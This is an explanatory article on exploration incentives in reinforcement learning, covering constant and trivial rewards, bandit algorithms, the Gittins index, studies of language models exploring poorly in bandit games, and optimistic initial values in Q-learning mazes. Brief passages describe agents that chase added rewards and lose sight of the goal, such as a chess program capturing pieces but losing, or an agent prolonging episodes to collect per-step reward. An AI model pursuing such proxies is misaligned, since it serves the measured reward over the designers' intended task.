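# Exploration incentives in reinforcement learning: why a constant reward can leave an agent no reason to try untested actions

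## How rewards give an agent a reason to try something new

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. After each action, the agent receives a number, the reward, for that action only, so it has to try an action to find out what that action earns. In supervised learning, by contrast, the learner is given the correct answer for every example.

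Designers usually hope that the reward will lead the agent to try untested actions, and some rewards do. Others, including some that are high at every step, give the agent no reason to try anything new. Much of the research on exploration concerns how to provide that reason.

### The learning loop

Barto and Sutton, in the second edition of their reinforcement learning textbook, describe a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It has two states, high and low battery charge. In either state, the robot can search for cans or wait for people to bring them. When the charge is low, it can also return to its base and recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

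Training aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, and usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 2 give a return of 1 + 0 + 1.62 = 2.62. Discounting keeps the sum finite for a robot that works indefinitely. Other tasks, such as games of chess, come in episodes that end when the task finishes or a time limit is reached.

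A Q-value is the return to expect from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. Suppose that waiting brings one can per step on average and searching brings two, that a search drains a high battery to low half the time, and that a search on a low battery ends in a rescue half the time. The best policy is then to search when the charge is high and recharge when it is low. At a high charge, the Q-value of searching is about 13.8. The Q-value of waiting is 13.4, only slightly lower, because it assumes that the robot waits once and then acts well, whereas waiting forever yields only 10.

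The robot starts without these figures and has to estimate them. One standard update moves the old estimate a small step towards the sum of the reward just received and γ times the highest estimate in the next state.

### Exploration and exploitation

A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest current estimate. Suppose all the robot's estimates start at zero, and on its first step, with a high charge, it happens to wait and somebody brings it a can. The estimate for waiting rises above zero while the estimate for searching stays there, so the robot waits forever. Its estimate for waiting climbs towards 10, which is the correct value of always waiting, but it never finds the policy worth 13.8.

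An agent exploits when it uses what it already knows to earn reward, and explores when it takes actions whose results it does not yet know well. Exploring normally earns less reward in the short run. Barto and Sutton tested a greedy method, which never explores, on 2,000 random problems, each with ten actions and noisy rewards. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems, and earned a reward of about 1 per step when the best possible was about 1.55. In the other problems, its first samples of the best action gave low rewards, and it never tried that action again.

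Kaelbling, Littman and Moore point out in their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, that the longer an agent will go on acting, the more exploration is justified, because settling early on a poor action does more damage.

### Sparse and dense rewards

Rewards also differ in how often they give the agent information. A dense reward varies on most steps, so it reflects partial progress. Barto and Sutton mention walking robots that earn reward in proportion to their forward motion, so a slightly better stride earns slightly more. A sparse reward is zero except at rare events, such as a win at chess.

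A task might give a reward of 1 for ten correct moves in a row, with four possible moves each time, and 0 otherwise. An agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). Until its first success, every reward it receives is zero, so it cannot distinguish this sparse reward from a constant one.

Making the reward denser, the obvious remedy, can lead the agent to pursue the added rewards instead of the goal. Barto and Sutton advise against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture pieces and still lose the game.

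### Why a constant reward makes all policies equal

Suppose every action in every state earns the same reward c, and every episode lasts exactly T steps. Whatever the agent does, its return is

G = c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ),

or simply cT without discounting. No action appears anywhere in the formula. Every policy therefore has the same expected return, every policy is optimal, and nothing in the objective favours a trial of an untested action. The size and sign of c make no difference. For a task without end the return becomes c/(1 − γ), and the conclusion is the same.

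Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call a reward trivial if all policies earn the same expected return under it. In their setting, which is endless and discounted, all constant rewards are trivial, but so are some rewards that vary. For example, the can robot with γ = 0.9 could receive −1 when its charge drops from high to low, +0.9 when it goes from low to high, −0.1 when it stays high and 0 when it stays low. These rewards vary, but a robot that starts with a high charge has a return of −1 whatever it does. Keeping the charge high forever gives −0.1 per step, which sums to −1 after discounting. Draining the battery at once and leaving it low gives −1 immediately and 0 afterwards. An agent has no reason to prefer one action over another when all policies have equal returns, and a constant reward is only the simplest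 way to make them equal.

The fixed episode length matters just as much. If the agent's actions can end the episode early, the length T depends on the policy, and so does the return. The agent then maximizes its return by prolonging the episode if the constant reward c is positive, and by ending it quickly if c is negative.

### Three questions about a trial

The proof concerns the objective. A real agent also has estimates and an update rule, and discussions of exploration often run the three together. It helps to ask separately:

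- Would an ideal planner with this objective value the trial?
- Do the learner's current estimates rank the untried action highest?
- Does the learning update reinforce variety?

Kaelbling and colleagues describe such a planner for a row of slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. It counts each machine's pulls (n) and payouts (w). If it starts by assuming all payout chances are equally likely, it estimates the probability of a payout on the next pull as (w + 1)/(n + 2). It then works backwards from the last pull to find the best choice for every possible set of counts. The value it calculates for trying an untested machine automatically includes the benefit of what the trial might reveal (the value of information). If every machine is known to always pay c, that benefit is zero, because no result could change what the planner earns.

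The proof rules out a reason to explore only for a planner that knows the reward is constant. A planner that has received c from everything it has tried, but thinks another action might give more, can still have a reason to try it. Practical learners rarely carry out the planner's calculation, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of pulls.

A greedy learner always chooses the action with the highest estimated value. If the can robot receives a reward of 1 per step whatever it does, every true Q-value is 10. When the estimates start at zero, the estimate for the first action the robot takes at high charge rises above zero while the other stays at zero, so the robot repeats the first action whenever its charge is high. The reward gives no grounds for this habit, and an ideal planner would be indifferent between the actions. If the estimates had started at 20,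 an approach known as optimistic initial values, trying either action would have lowered its estimate and soon left the other ranked higher, so the robot would have tried both.

Other learners adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and the update rule affects how varied their actions remain. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a rule that makes an action more probable when it succeeds, and all others less so, but changes nothing when it fails. If a learner using this rule has two actions at 50% each, a step size of 0.1, and a constant reward that counts as success, the first action it takes rises to 55%. It is then more likely to repeat that action than to try the other.

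On average, the rule leaves each action's probability unchanged. An action with probability p gains 0.1(1 − p) when the learner takes it and loses 0.1p when the learner takes the other one, and these changes cancel when weighted by how often each happens. But the probabilities still move randomly with each choice, and the survey reports that the rule always converges on a single action. The learner therefore stops varying its actions even though both earn the same reward.

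Barto and Sutton's gradient bandit algorithm compares each reward with a baseline, the average of the rewards so far, and uses the difference to adjust its action probabilities. Under a constant reward the difference is always zero, so the probabilities stay where they started. Without the baseline, a positive reward would raise the probability of whichever action was taken. In their test on ten-action problems with average rewards around 4, removing the baseline made the algorithm clearly worse at finding the best action.

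### Four meanings of "constant reward"

Researchers use the phrase, or something close to it, for four different situations:

- Every action earns the same reward, so that with a fixed episode length no policy beats any other.
- The designer adds the same constant to every reward in a task that already tells good actions from bad (a reward shift).
- The agent earns a fixed amount for every step on which the episode has not ended (a survival bonus), so its actions affect the return through the number of steps.
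- Training compares several answers to the same question, and all of them receive equal rewards, so none stands out from the rest of its group.

Adding 1 to the can robot's reward on every step raises the value of the best policy from 13.8 to 23.8 and the value of waiting forever from 10 to 20, so the gap between them stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a more general result for Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of the loop. It shows that adding a second reward under which all policies tie never changes how policies rank under the original reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) notes that in an endless task without discounting, a constant shift makes the values infinite. A shift can still change how a learner behaves, because it moves the true returns relative to the learner's starting estimates. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration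 and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) treats a shift as equivalent to changing those estimates.

### Exploration that ignores the reward

If neither the reward nor the agent's estimates favour trying an untested action, the designer can build trials into the agent's behaviour. The simplest method is ε-greedy. With probability ε the agent picks uniformly at random among all its actions, and otherwise it takes the action it estimates to be best. On Barto and Sutton's ten-action problems with ε = 0.1, an agent that has identified the best action takes it only 91% of the time, including 1% from random picks. With ε = 0.01 the agent learned more slowly but would eventually have done better. The can robot has two actions when its charge is high. With ε = 0.1 it would search on about one in twenty of those steps even while it ranked waiting higher, which is enough to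 start correcting its estimates.

Kaelbling and colleagues object that when ε-greedy exploration picks an action at random, it is no more likely to try a promising action than a hopeless one. The method is even weaker when a reward requires a long sequence of unfamiliar actions. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent has a 2.5% chance of taking any particular non-greedy action at each step, so its chance of taking ten specific non-greedy actions in a row is about one in 10¹⁶. If it chose uniformly at random at every step, the chance would be about one in a million.

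An entropy bonus builds variety into the objective. Policy entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its choices:

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability of action a and the sum runs over all actions. It is zero if the agent always does the same thing, and it reaches its maximum, log k, when all k actions are equally likely. Skalse and Abate give the formula for an objective that includes it: at each step the agent earns its reward plus α times the entropy of its policy in the current state, where α is a weight that the designer sets. In a single choice between actions that pay 1 and 2, with α = 1, the best policy takes the better action about 73% of the time. A smaller α brings it closer to greedy.

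If the reward is constant, the reward part of the return is the same for every policy, so only the entropy bonus can make the agent prefer one policy to another. When every state has the same number of actions, the bonus is largest if the agent always chooses uniformly at random. The can robot would deviate slightly from this because it has three actions when its battery is low and only two when it is high. The low-battery state therefore allows more entropy, so the robot would lean towards draining its battery for reasons unrelated to collecting cans.

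Under a constant reward, an entropy bonus makes an agent vary its actions but doesn't steer it toward unfamiliar states. A robot that steps left or right along a corridor by the toss of a fair coin is typically only about 100 steps from its starting point after 10,000 tosses, and it spends most of that time on ground it has already covered. The bonus is the same whether the robot tosses the coin in a familiar stretch or at the edge of one it hasn't visited. To reward unfamiliar states more, the designer needs a reward that depends on what the agent has already seen, such as an exploration bonus that shrinks as states become familiar.

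## A choice between a known payout and an untested option

The value of trying an option is easiest to calculate in a task with no states to move between. Such a task is called a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In each round the agent picks one option, or arm, and receives a reward drawn from that arm's fixed but unknown distribution. The choice doesn't change the arms, so only what the agent has learned carries over to the next round. Barto and Sutton's ten-action problems were multi-armed bandits.

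Most of what follows needs only two options. Option A always pays c, and the agent knows this. Option B is untested and may pay more or less than A. With probability 0.3 it pays 1 every time, and otherwise it pays 0 every time, so a single trial reveals which. How high must c be before the agent has no reason to try B?

### What a trial costs and what it can earn

Take c = 0.5. B pays 0.3 on average, so trying it costs the agent 0.2 in expected reward for that round. If B turns out to pay 1, the agent stays with it and earns an extra 0.5 in every round that remains. If B pays 0, the agent goes back to A. Each remaining round is therefore worth an extra 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on average, and the expected gain from testing B at the start of a game of T rounds is

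0.15(T − 1) − 0.2.

| Rounds | Always A | Try B first | Gain from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 | +0.10 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 | +1.15 |

On average, the trial lowers the total reward in a game of one or two rounds and raises it in a game of three or more. If the trial is worth making, the agent should make it in the first round, because a later trial gives up the same 0.2 and leaves fewer rounds in which to use the result.

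The 0.15 is the value of information per round, which is the agent's expected reward if it knows B's type before choosing, minus the expected reward of its best choice without knowing. An agent that knew B's type without having to try it would earn an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 per round instead of 0.5. The value of information is never negative, since the agent can ignore what it learns, and it is zero whenever no result could change the agent's choice. This is true in the last round, when a trial comes too late to help, and when c is 1 or more, because B can't do better. It is also true when the agent knows that all options give the same reward, as with Kaelbling and colleagues' slot machines.

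### The break-even payout

Suppose now that the game never ends and the agent discounts later rewards by γ per round. The two plans are worth

- always A: c/(1 − γ)
- B first: 0.3/(1 − γ) + 0.7γc/(1 − γ)

In the second line, the first term covers the 30% chance that B pays 1 forever. The other term covers the 70% chance that B pays nothing and the agent lives off A from the second round on. Setting the two plans equal and solving for c gives the break-even payout

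c* = 0.3/(1 − 0.7γ).

At γ = 0.9 the break-even is 0.3/0.37, or about 0.81. An agent with γ = 0 counts only the current round's payout, so its break-even is 0.3, B's average payout. The break-even is 0.46 at γ = 0.5 and 0.98 at γ = 0.99, and it approaches 1 as γ approaches 1.

With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, testing B is worth 6.15, against 5 for staying with A. With c = 0.9, testing is worth 8.67 against 9, so even an ideal planner takes A forever and never finds out whether B was better. This is the right choice, because testing B would lose 0.6 on average in the first round for a 30% chance of gaining an extra 0.1 per round afterwards, which is too little at this discount rate. A higher c weakens the case for testing B because it increases the average first-round loss (c − 0.3) and reduces the possible gain in each later round (1 − c). Adding the same amount to both options' payouts, a reward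 shift, would change neither quantity.

The break-even payout is B's Gittins index. An arm's index is the sure payout per round at which a planner would be indifferent between taking that payout forever and playing the arm first, with the option to switch to the sure payout at any time. It also equals the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted number of rounds that the agent can get from the arm by choosing when to give up on it. B's ratio is highest if the agent gives up after a 0. At γ = 0.9, the expected discounted reward is then 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the expected discounted number of rounds is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7, which again gives 0.81. After the trial, B's index becomes 1 or 0, while A's index remains c throughout.

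Gittins proved that with independent arms, endless play and a fixed discount factor, an agent does best by always choosing the arm with the highest index. It can calculate each arm's index separately, whereas the planner described by Kaelbling and colleagues needs a much larger calculation over all arms jointly. The arm with the highest index may not have the highest average payout. For example, an option C that has a 0.5 probability of always paying 0.7, and otherwise always pays 0, averages 0.35. That is higher than B's 0.3, but C's index at γ = 0.9 is only 0.64, lower than B's. If A pays 0.5, the best plan is to try B, then C if B fails, then A if both fail. The agent tries B first because B's best outcome is better than C's and a bad outcome uses up only one round. The theorem requires arms to stay unchanged while the agent plays others, so it does not extend to most tasks in which actions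 lead to new states.

### The greedy learner and its regret

A greedy learner with the same beliefs as the planner expects 0.5 from A and 0.3 from B, so it chooses A no matter how many rounds remain. A always gives exactly the reward the learner expected, so its estimates don't change and it never tries B.

Regret is the difference between the expected payout of the best arm and that of the arm the agent chose, summed over all rounds. If B pays 1, the greedy learner's regret grows by 0.5 per round. If B pays 0, it has no regret. The average is 0.15 per round, or 150 after 1,000 rounds. An agent that tests B first loses 0.5 once if B pays 0 and nothing if B pays 1, so its average regret is 0.35 however long the game lasts.

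Researchers usually count an algorithm as a success if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds (sublinear regret), because the average loss per round then shrinks towards zero. The greedy learner's regret is linear. When payouts are noisy, one trial no longer reveals an option's average payout, and the regret of any method that does well across all problems must grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

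Regret counts a loss in round 1,000 as much as one in round 1, while a discounting planner gives the later loss less weight. With c = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, the ideal planner never tests B, so if B pays 1, the planner's regret grows by 0.1 every round. Algorithms that aim for low regret will therefore test some options that such a planner would be right not to test.

### Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

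An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm scores each arm by the highest payout that is still plausible and picks the top score. In a common version, UCB1, the score is

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds played and n is the number of times the agent has chosen this arm. The second term is large for arms with few trials and shrinks as trials accumulate. An arm with no trials has an unlimited bonus, so the algorithm begins by playing every arm once.

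In the example with c = 0.5, UCB1 tests B in one of the first two rounds. Suppose B's payout is 0. Both arms then have a bonus of 1.18, so A scores 1.68, B scores 1.18, and the algorithm chooses A. By the fifth round, A has been tried three times and its score has fallen to 1.46, while B's has grown to 1.67, so the algorithm tries B again. Over 100 rounds it chooses B about 14 times and loses about 7 in total payout compared with always choosing A. These repeats would make sense if B's payouts were noisy. A version designed for a constant payout from B would start with an upper bound of 1 for B, try it once for any c below 1, and lower the bound to 0 after seeing a payout of 0.

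Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a bonus. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's possible rewards, draws one possibility from it, and takes the arm that would be best if the draw were true. In the example, the draw gives B a reward of 1 with probability 0.3, so the agent tries B with probability 0.3 in each round until it has done so once. It first tries B in round 3.3 on average, and the chance that it has not tried B after ten rounds is 2.8%. If B gives 0, the agent loses 0.5 in the round when it tries B. If B gives 1, the agent loses 0.5 in each round before it tries B, and there are 2.3 such rounds on average. Its average regret in a long game is 0.7, which is twice that of an agent that tests B at once but far below the greedy learner's.

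Neither UCB1 nor Thompson sampling accounts for the number of rounds left. In a one-round game, UCB1 could still try B, which is the losing choice, and Thompson sampling would do so 30% of the time. This hardly matters in long games, and both methods have an advantage over ε-greedy's random picks because they largely stop choosing an arm once the evidence against it is strong. Starting B's estimate above 0.5 (an optimistic initial value) would also lead the agent to try B.

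### When greedy choice is enough

A greedy learner can fail even if it has tried every arm. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5, and each gives 0 otherwise. If the learner begins with one sample of each, there is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the better arm gives 0 and the worse one gives 1. The worse arm's average then stays above zero, while the better arm's average remains at 0, so the learner never returns to the better arm.

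Sometimes, though, a learner can find out about one arm by playing another. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out when this is enough for a greedy learner to succeed. Their learner knows a set of possible worlds, each with an average payout for every arm. In each round it finds the world that best fits its data and plays the best arm in that world.

They show that the learner's risk of getting stuck on a poor arm depends on whether the true world has a decoy. A decoy is another possible world whose best arm is a poor choice in the true world but pays the same on average in both. In the running example, if B really pays 1, the world in which B pays 0 is a decoy, because A is the best arm there and pays 0.5 in both worlds. If B's payouts are noisy, an unlucky first sample of B can make the decoy fit the data better. The learner then takes A, and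 it can't tell the two worlds apart however often A pays out.

If a decoy exists and the greedy learner starts with one noisy sample per arm, it has some chance of getting stuck forever, and its expected regret grows linearly. Without a decoy, its regret grows only logarithmically. For example, suppose A paid 0.5 in the world where B pays 1, and 0.6 in the world where B pays 0. A's payouts would then reveal what B pays, and the greedy learner would find the best arm without deliberate exploration. Slivkins and colleagues add that the problems where greedy choice succeeds are easy for almost any algorithm, provided it drops an arm once it is confident of what the arm pays and that the arm isn't the best.

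Researchers have found that decoys make the greedy learner fail in almost all problems where payouts depend linearly on an arm's features, and also where all that is known is that similar arms have similar payouts. The learner does better in some contextual bandits, where each round brings new information about the situation, such as which visitor has arrived at a website. If payouts are linear and the visitors are varied enough, the best-looking arm changes from one visitor to the next, so the learner tries different arms without deliberately exploring.

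The size of the problem is less clear than its existence. The proven lower bound on the chance of getting stuck can be extremely small, and separate large-scale experiments have found greedy methods competitive in some settings. Greedy methods also have practical advantages, since exploration can leave today's user worse off for the benefit of later ones, and a shopping site can't force its customers to try unreviewed products.

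### Language models in bandit tests

A language model can play a bandit game through text. The prompt describes the arms and lists past choices and rewards, and the model replies with its next choice. Its weights don't change during the game, so any exploration has to come from how it responds to the history in the prompt.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early test, which used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main problem, one of five arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four did so with probability 0.4. The researchers varied the prompt's wording, how the history was presented and whether the model reasoned step by step. They counted suffix failures, runs in which the model never chose the best arm again after a given round.

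In half of its 100-round runs, GPT-4 with the most basic prompt never chose the best arm after round 50. The same happened in 48% of runs for a greedy algorithm, 2% for UCB and 1% for Thompson sampling. Rewards alone would have hidden the problem, because the median run with the basic prompt earned more than the median UCB run. Some runs happened to settle on the best arm early and did very well. In games of 500 rounds, GPT-4 chose the best arm only a handful of times in more than 60% of runs, and its average reward fell well behind.

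The only combination of model and prompt that succeeded was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each arm's average reward and number of trials, and an instruction to reason step by step. Over 40 runs of 200 rounds, it had suffix failures in 3% of runs, compared with 12% without the summary. Two other prompts, which asked GPT-4 for a probability for each arm, avoided suffix failures only because the model kept spreading its choices almost evenly and never narrowed them down. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 chose the arm with the best average in only about half the rounds, so greed alone doesn't explain its failure. Most configurations had only 10 or 20 runs, so small differences between prompts mean little.

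In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They measured the share of arms each model tried at least once in 50 rounds. With ten arms and step-by-step reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms and the two larger models tried 65%. Without the reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models mostly stopped trying new arms after the first ten rounds. The smallest model also tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if its rewards were low, whereas the largest mostly chose the best arm it had already tried.

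Schmied and colleagues also asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the correct arm 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21% of the time and chose the best-scoring arm it had already tried 58% of the time. The researchers call this a knowing-doing gap. In a different experiment, they made the agent try every arm first, and the 27-billion-parameter model came close to UCB, which suggests that the models could make good use of trials once they had them.

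Reinforcement learning on bandit games helped somewhat, with the smallest model trying 12% more of the arms afterward. Adding a bonus of 1 for each untried action during training raised coverage from about 50% to 70%. In the running example, such a bonus would make an untried B worth 1.3 on average in the current round, compared with 0.5 for A, so a greedy agent would choose B.

Training on the payouts alone doesn't reliably have this effect. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning on bandits had lower regret than the original model but more often abandoned the best arm permanently. Both can happen because a learner that commits early avoids the regret of trying worse arms in every game where its early favourite is the best arm. Over a limited number of rounds, this benefit can outweigh its losses in the games where the favourite is wrong.

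Newer models still have this problem. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had GPT-5, GPT-4 and a small Qwen model delegate arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. In 30 games of 50 rounds, all three models tended to settle on one agent, often the worse one, within the first few rounds and keep it to the end. Some of this is bad luck. Even after 25 questions each, the worse agent would have the better record about a fifth of the time. But with the same odds, the UCB algorithm kept testing both agents and mostly ended up favouring the better one.

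Telling a model to explore can help, but not reliably. *Exploration with Foundation Models (2025)* found that models often committed early to worse arms when the prompt left them to infer that they needed to explore. But in larger tests by Choi and colleagues, models told to balance exploration and exploitation often did worse than choosing partners at random. Their results improved when a UCB-style rule chose partners for them.

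Longer reasoning seems to help more with interpreting evidence than with gathering it. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured the two separately with a task in which, unlike in a standard bandit, the trials themselves earn nothing. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the 90% button. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the losses from poor final guesses by 10.9 percentage points, but the losses from poorly chosen presses by only 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at interpreting the evidence, but every model chose its presses less well than people did. In tasks with payouts, *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that reasoning raised models' deliberate exploration to human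 levels when the arms stayed the same, but not when their payouts changed over time.

A language model also brings expectations to a bandit that an ordinary algorithm lacks. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three models on a bandit with three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25. In the main comparison the payouts had no noise, so, as with option B, one trial was enough to learn what an arm paid. With meaningless labels, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did about as well as UCB1. When the researchers labelled the worst arm "Highest" and the best arm "Lowest" in a clothing-recommendation task, OLMo-3.1-32B chose the worst arm in every round. Gemini resisted most but not all misleading labels.

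Austin and colleagues then changed the payouts to −25, −50 and −75. This is a reward shift of −100, so the best plan stays the same, but the models tried more arms, except where they were already trying all of them. In a follow-up test, Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch arms after a first reward just below zero than after one just above it. Gemini showed this effect in only one setting. The main experiment had ten runs per condition, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models learned from their training text what rewards usually look like, and judge a payout against that scale. A greedy learner whose estimates for untried arms start at zero would behave in much the same way, staying with an arm after any positive payout and moving to the next after any negative one.

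## A maze agent paid plus one, zero or minus one per step

A greedy learner's starting estimates matter even more in a maze than in a bandit, because each action's estimate also depends on the estimates in the next state.

The usual method for learning these estimates is Q-learning, which Watkins published in 1989. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates its estimate for that action:

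Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the difference between what the agent just observed and its previous estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate. If the environment has no randomness, α can be 1, which makes the new estimate r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

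### One state and two actions

The smallest possible maze has one state and two actions, A and B, which both lead back to it. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 1, and start both estimates at 0. The agent is greedy and tosses a coin when the estimates tie. Suppose the first toss picks A in every case, and in the −1 case any later toss in the first four steps also picks A.

| After step | +1 per step: A, B | 0 per step: A, B | −1 per step: A, B |
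|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| 2 | 1.9, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| 3 | 2.71, 0 | 0, 0 | −1.9, −1 |
| 4 | 3.44, 0 | 0, 0 | −1.9, −1.9 |

With a reward of +1, A's estimate climbs towards 10 while B's stays at 0, so the agent never tries B. At 0, the estimates never change, so the agent chooses between A and B at random at every step. At −1, A's estimate falls below B's once the agent tries A, so it takes B next, and the two tie again. The agent keeps alternating in this way as both estimates fall towards −10.

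Since A and B give the same reward, none of these habits lowers the agent's return. If B instead gives 5 per step and A gives 1, taking B forever is worth 50 and taking A forever is worth 10. But if the first toss picks A, A's estimate rises to 1 while B's stays at 0, so the agent never tries B.

Starting both estimates at 50 fixes this. The first trial of A gives 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46, so B now ranks higher. A trial of B gives 5 + 0.9 × 50 = 50, so its estimate doesn't change and the agent keeps taking B. If the toss lands on B first, the two estimates stay tied at 50 until a later toss lands on A. After that single trial of A, the agent stays with B.

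### How high the starting estimates must be

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, worked out what separates the three columns of the table. If every step pays r and all estimates start at Q₀, the first update changes an estimate by

α(1 − γ)(r/(1 − γ) − Q₀).

The agent's behavior depends on whether its initial estimate, Q₀, is above or below r/(1 − γ), the value of collecting r forever. If Q₀ is above this threshold, trying an action lowers its estimate, so the agent next tries something new. If Q₀ is below it, trying an action raises its estimate, so the agent repeats itself, which the researchers call "moving round in circles". If the two are equal, the agent behaves at random. For rewards of +1, 0 and −1, the thresholds are 10, 0 and −10, so an agent whose estimates start at zero repeats itself with the first reward, behaves at random with the second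 and tries new actions with the third. Even an agent that gets −1 per step would repeat itself if its estimates started at −20.

Clearing the threshold of one action isn't always enough. With estimates that start at 20, the agent in the example still leaves A when A pays 1, because 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. If A paid 3, though, its first trial would give 21, and the agent would stay with A although B pays 5. A designer who knows only that no reward exceeds 5 has to start at 50. The general rule for optimistic initial values is therefore to start every estimate at or above

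largest possible reward / (1 − γ),

since no return can be higher than that.

In a deterministic environment, this start keeps every estimate from falling below its true value. If no estimate in the table is too low, then r + γ max Q(s′, a′) isn't too low either, and neither is the updated estimate. A neglected action therefore never looks worse than it is, and the agent passes it over only when another action's estimate is at least as high. The update rule also explains why subtracting a constant from every reward can replace a higher start. Subtracting 5 from both payouts in the endless example gives −4 for A and 0 for B, and an agent that starts at zero then behaves exactly like the one that started at 50.

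In a maze with an exit that ends the episode, a reward of +1 per step also gives the agent a reason to stay inside. At γ = 0.9, staying forever has a discounted return of 10, so leaving is better only if the exit reward is more than 10. Rewards of 0 or −1 per step don't give the agent this reason to stay, and maze designers commonly use one or the other.

### Paying only for the goal

Koenig's *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (1997) compares two reward encodings. The goal-reward encoding gives a reward of 1 for the move that reaches the goal and 0 for every other move. It needs discounting, because otherwise a long route would earn as much as a short one. The action-penalty encoding gives a reward of −1 for every move, with no bonus for reaching the goal. In a deterministic maze, both encodings make the shortest route the best policy.

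The reward schemes differ greatly in their effect before the agent first reaches the goal. Under the goal reward, with zero starting estimates, every update until then gives 0 + γ × 0 = 0. The estimates all stay at zero, so the agent has no record of where it has been and can do no better than choose at random. If it broke ties in a fixed order instead, it could repeat the same loop forever.

How long the random search takes depends on what a mistake costs. Imagine a corridor in which the agent must move right 20 times in a row, and any wrong move returns it to the start. Each state has two actions. If E(k) is the average number of random steps needed for k right moves in a row, then the agent first needs E(k − 1) steps to get to the last state, takes one more, and half the time has to begin again:

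E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + ½E(k), so E(k) = 2E(k − 1) + 2 = 2^(k+1) − 2.

Reaching a goal five right moves away takes 62 steps on average, ten moves away takes 2,046 and twenty takes 2,097,150. Each additional state roughly doubles the number of steps. The version Koenig analyses has only one action in its start state, which lowers the average for 20 moves to about 1.57 million but doesn't change the rate of growth.

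Random exploration can also be slow when wrong moves are less drastic. In a second example of Koenig's, each state between the ends has three actions, one leading a step forward and two leading a step back. The agent can undo any mistake in one move, but an agent choosing at random moves backward twice as often as forward, and reaching a goal 20 steps away takes it about 4.2 million moves on average. In an ordinary corridor, with one action for each direction and a wall behind the start, the average is 420. Random exploration can work well under a goal reward, but it fails where most actions undo progress or a few undo a lot of it.

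### Charging for every action

Whitehead had already found this exponential growth, and researchers had proposed additions to the algorithm to avoid it, such as separate counts of how often the agent had tried each action. Koenig and Simmons proved in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (1993) that these additions were unnecessary, because Q-learning itself becomes tractable if the designer penalizes each action or changes the starting estimates. They developed the result in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996).

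With a penalty of 1 per step and no discounting, an estimate of −7 means that the goal should be seven moves away. Starting all estimates at zero is therefore very optimistic, because it treats every state as if it were already at the goal. Each step that doesn't reach the goal corrects some of that optimism in the table. Consider a corridor where the agent needs three right moves in a row and any wrong move returns it to the start. An agent that breaks every tie in favour of the wrong move makes the moves wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, right, and reaches the goal in ten steps. Random choice takes 14 on average.

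The advantage grows quickly with the length of the corridor. An action's estimate can never fall below minus the fewest steps to the goal starting with that action. In a corridor that takes 20 correct moves, these distances run from 20 down to 1 for the correct moves, which add up to 210. Each of the 20 wrong moves has a distance of 21, one step for the mistake and 20 for the whole corridor, which adds 420. The estimates can therefore fall by at most 630 in total. On balance each step lowers the total by one, except that wrong moves in the start state can add at most 21 extra steps. The agent must therefore reach the goal within 651 steps, compared with an average of 2.1 million for random choice.

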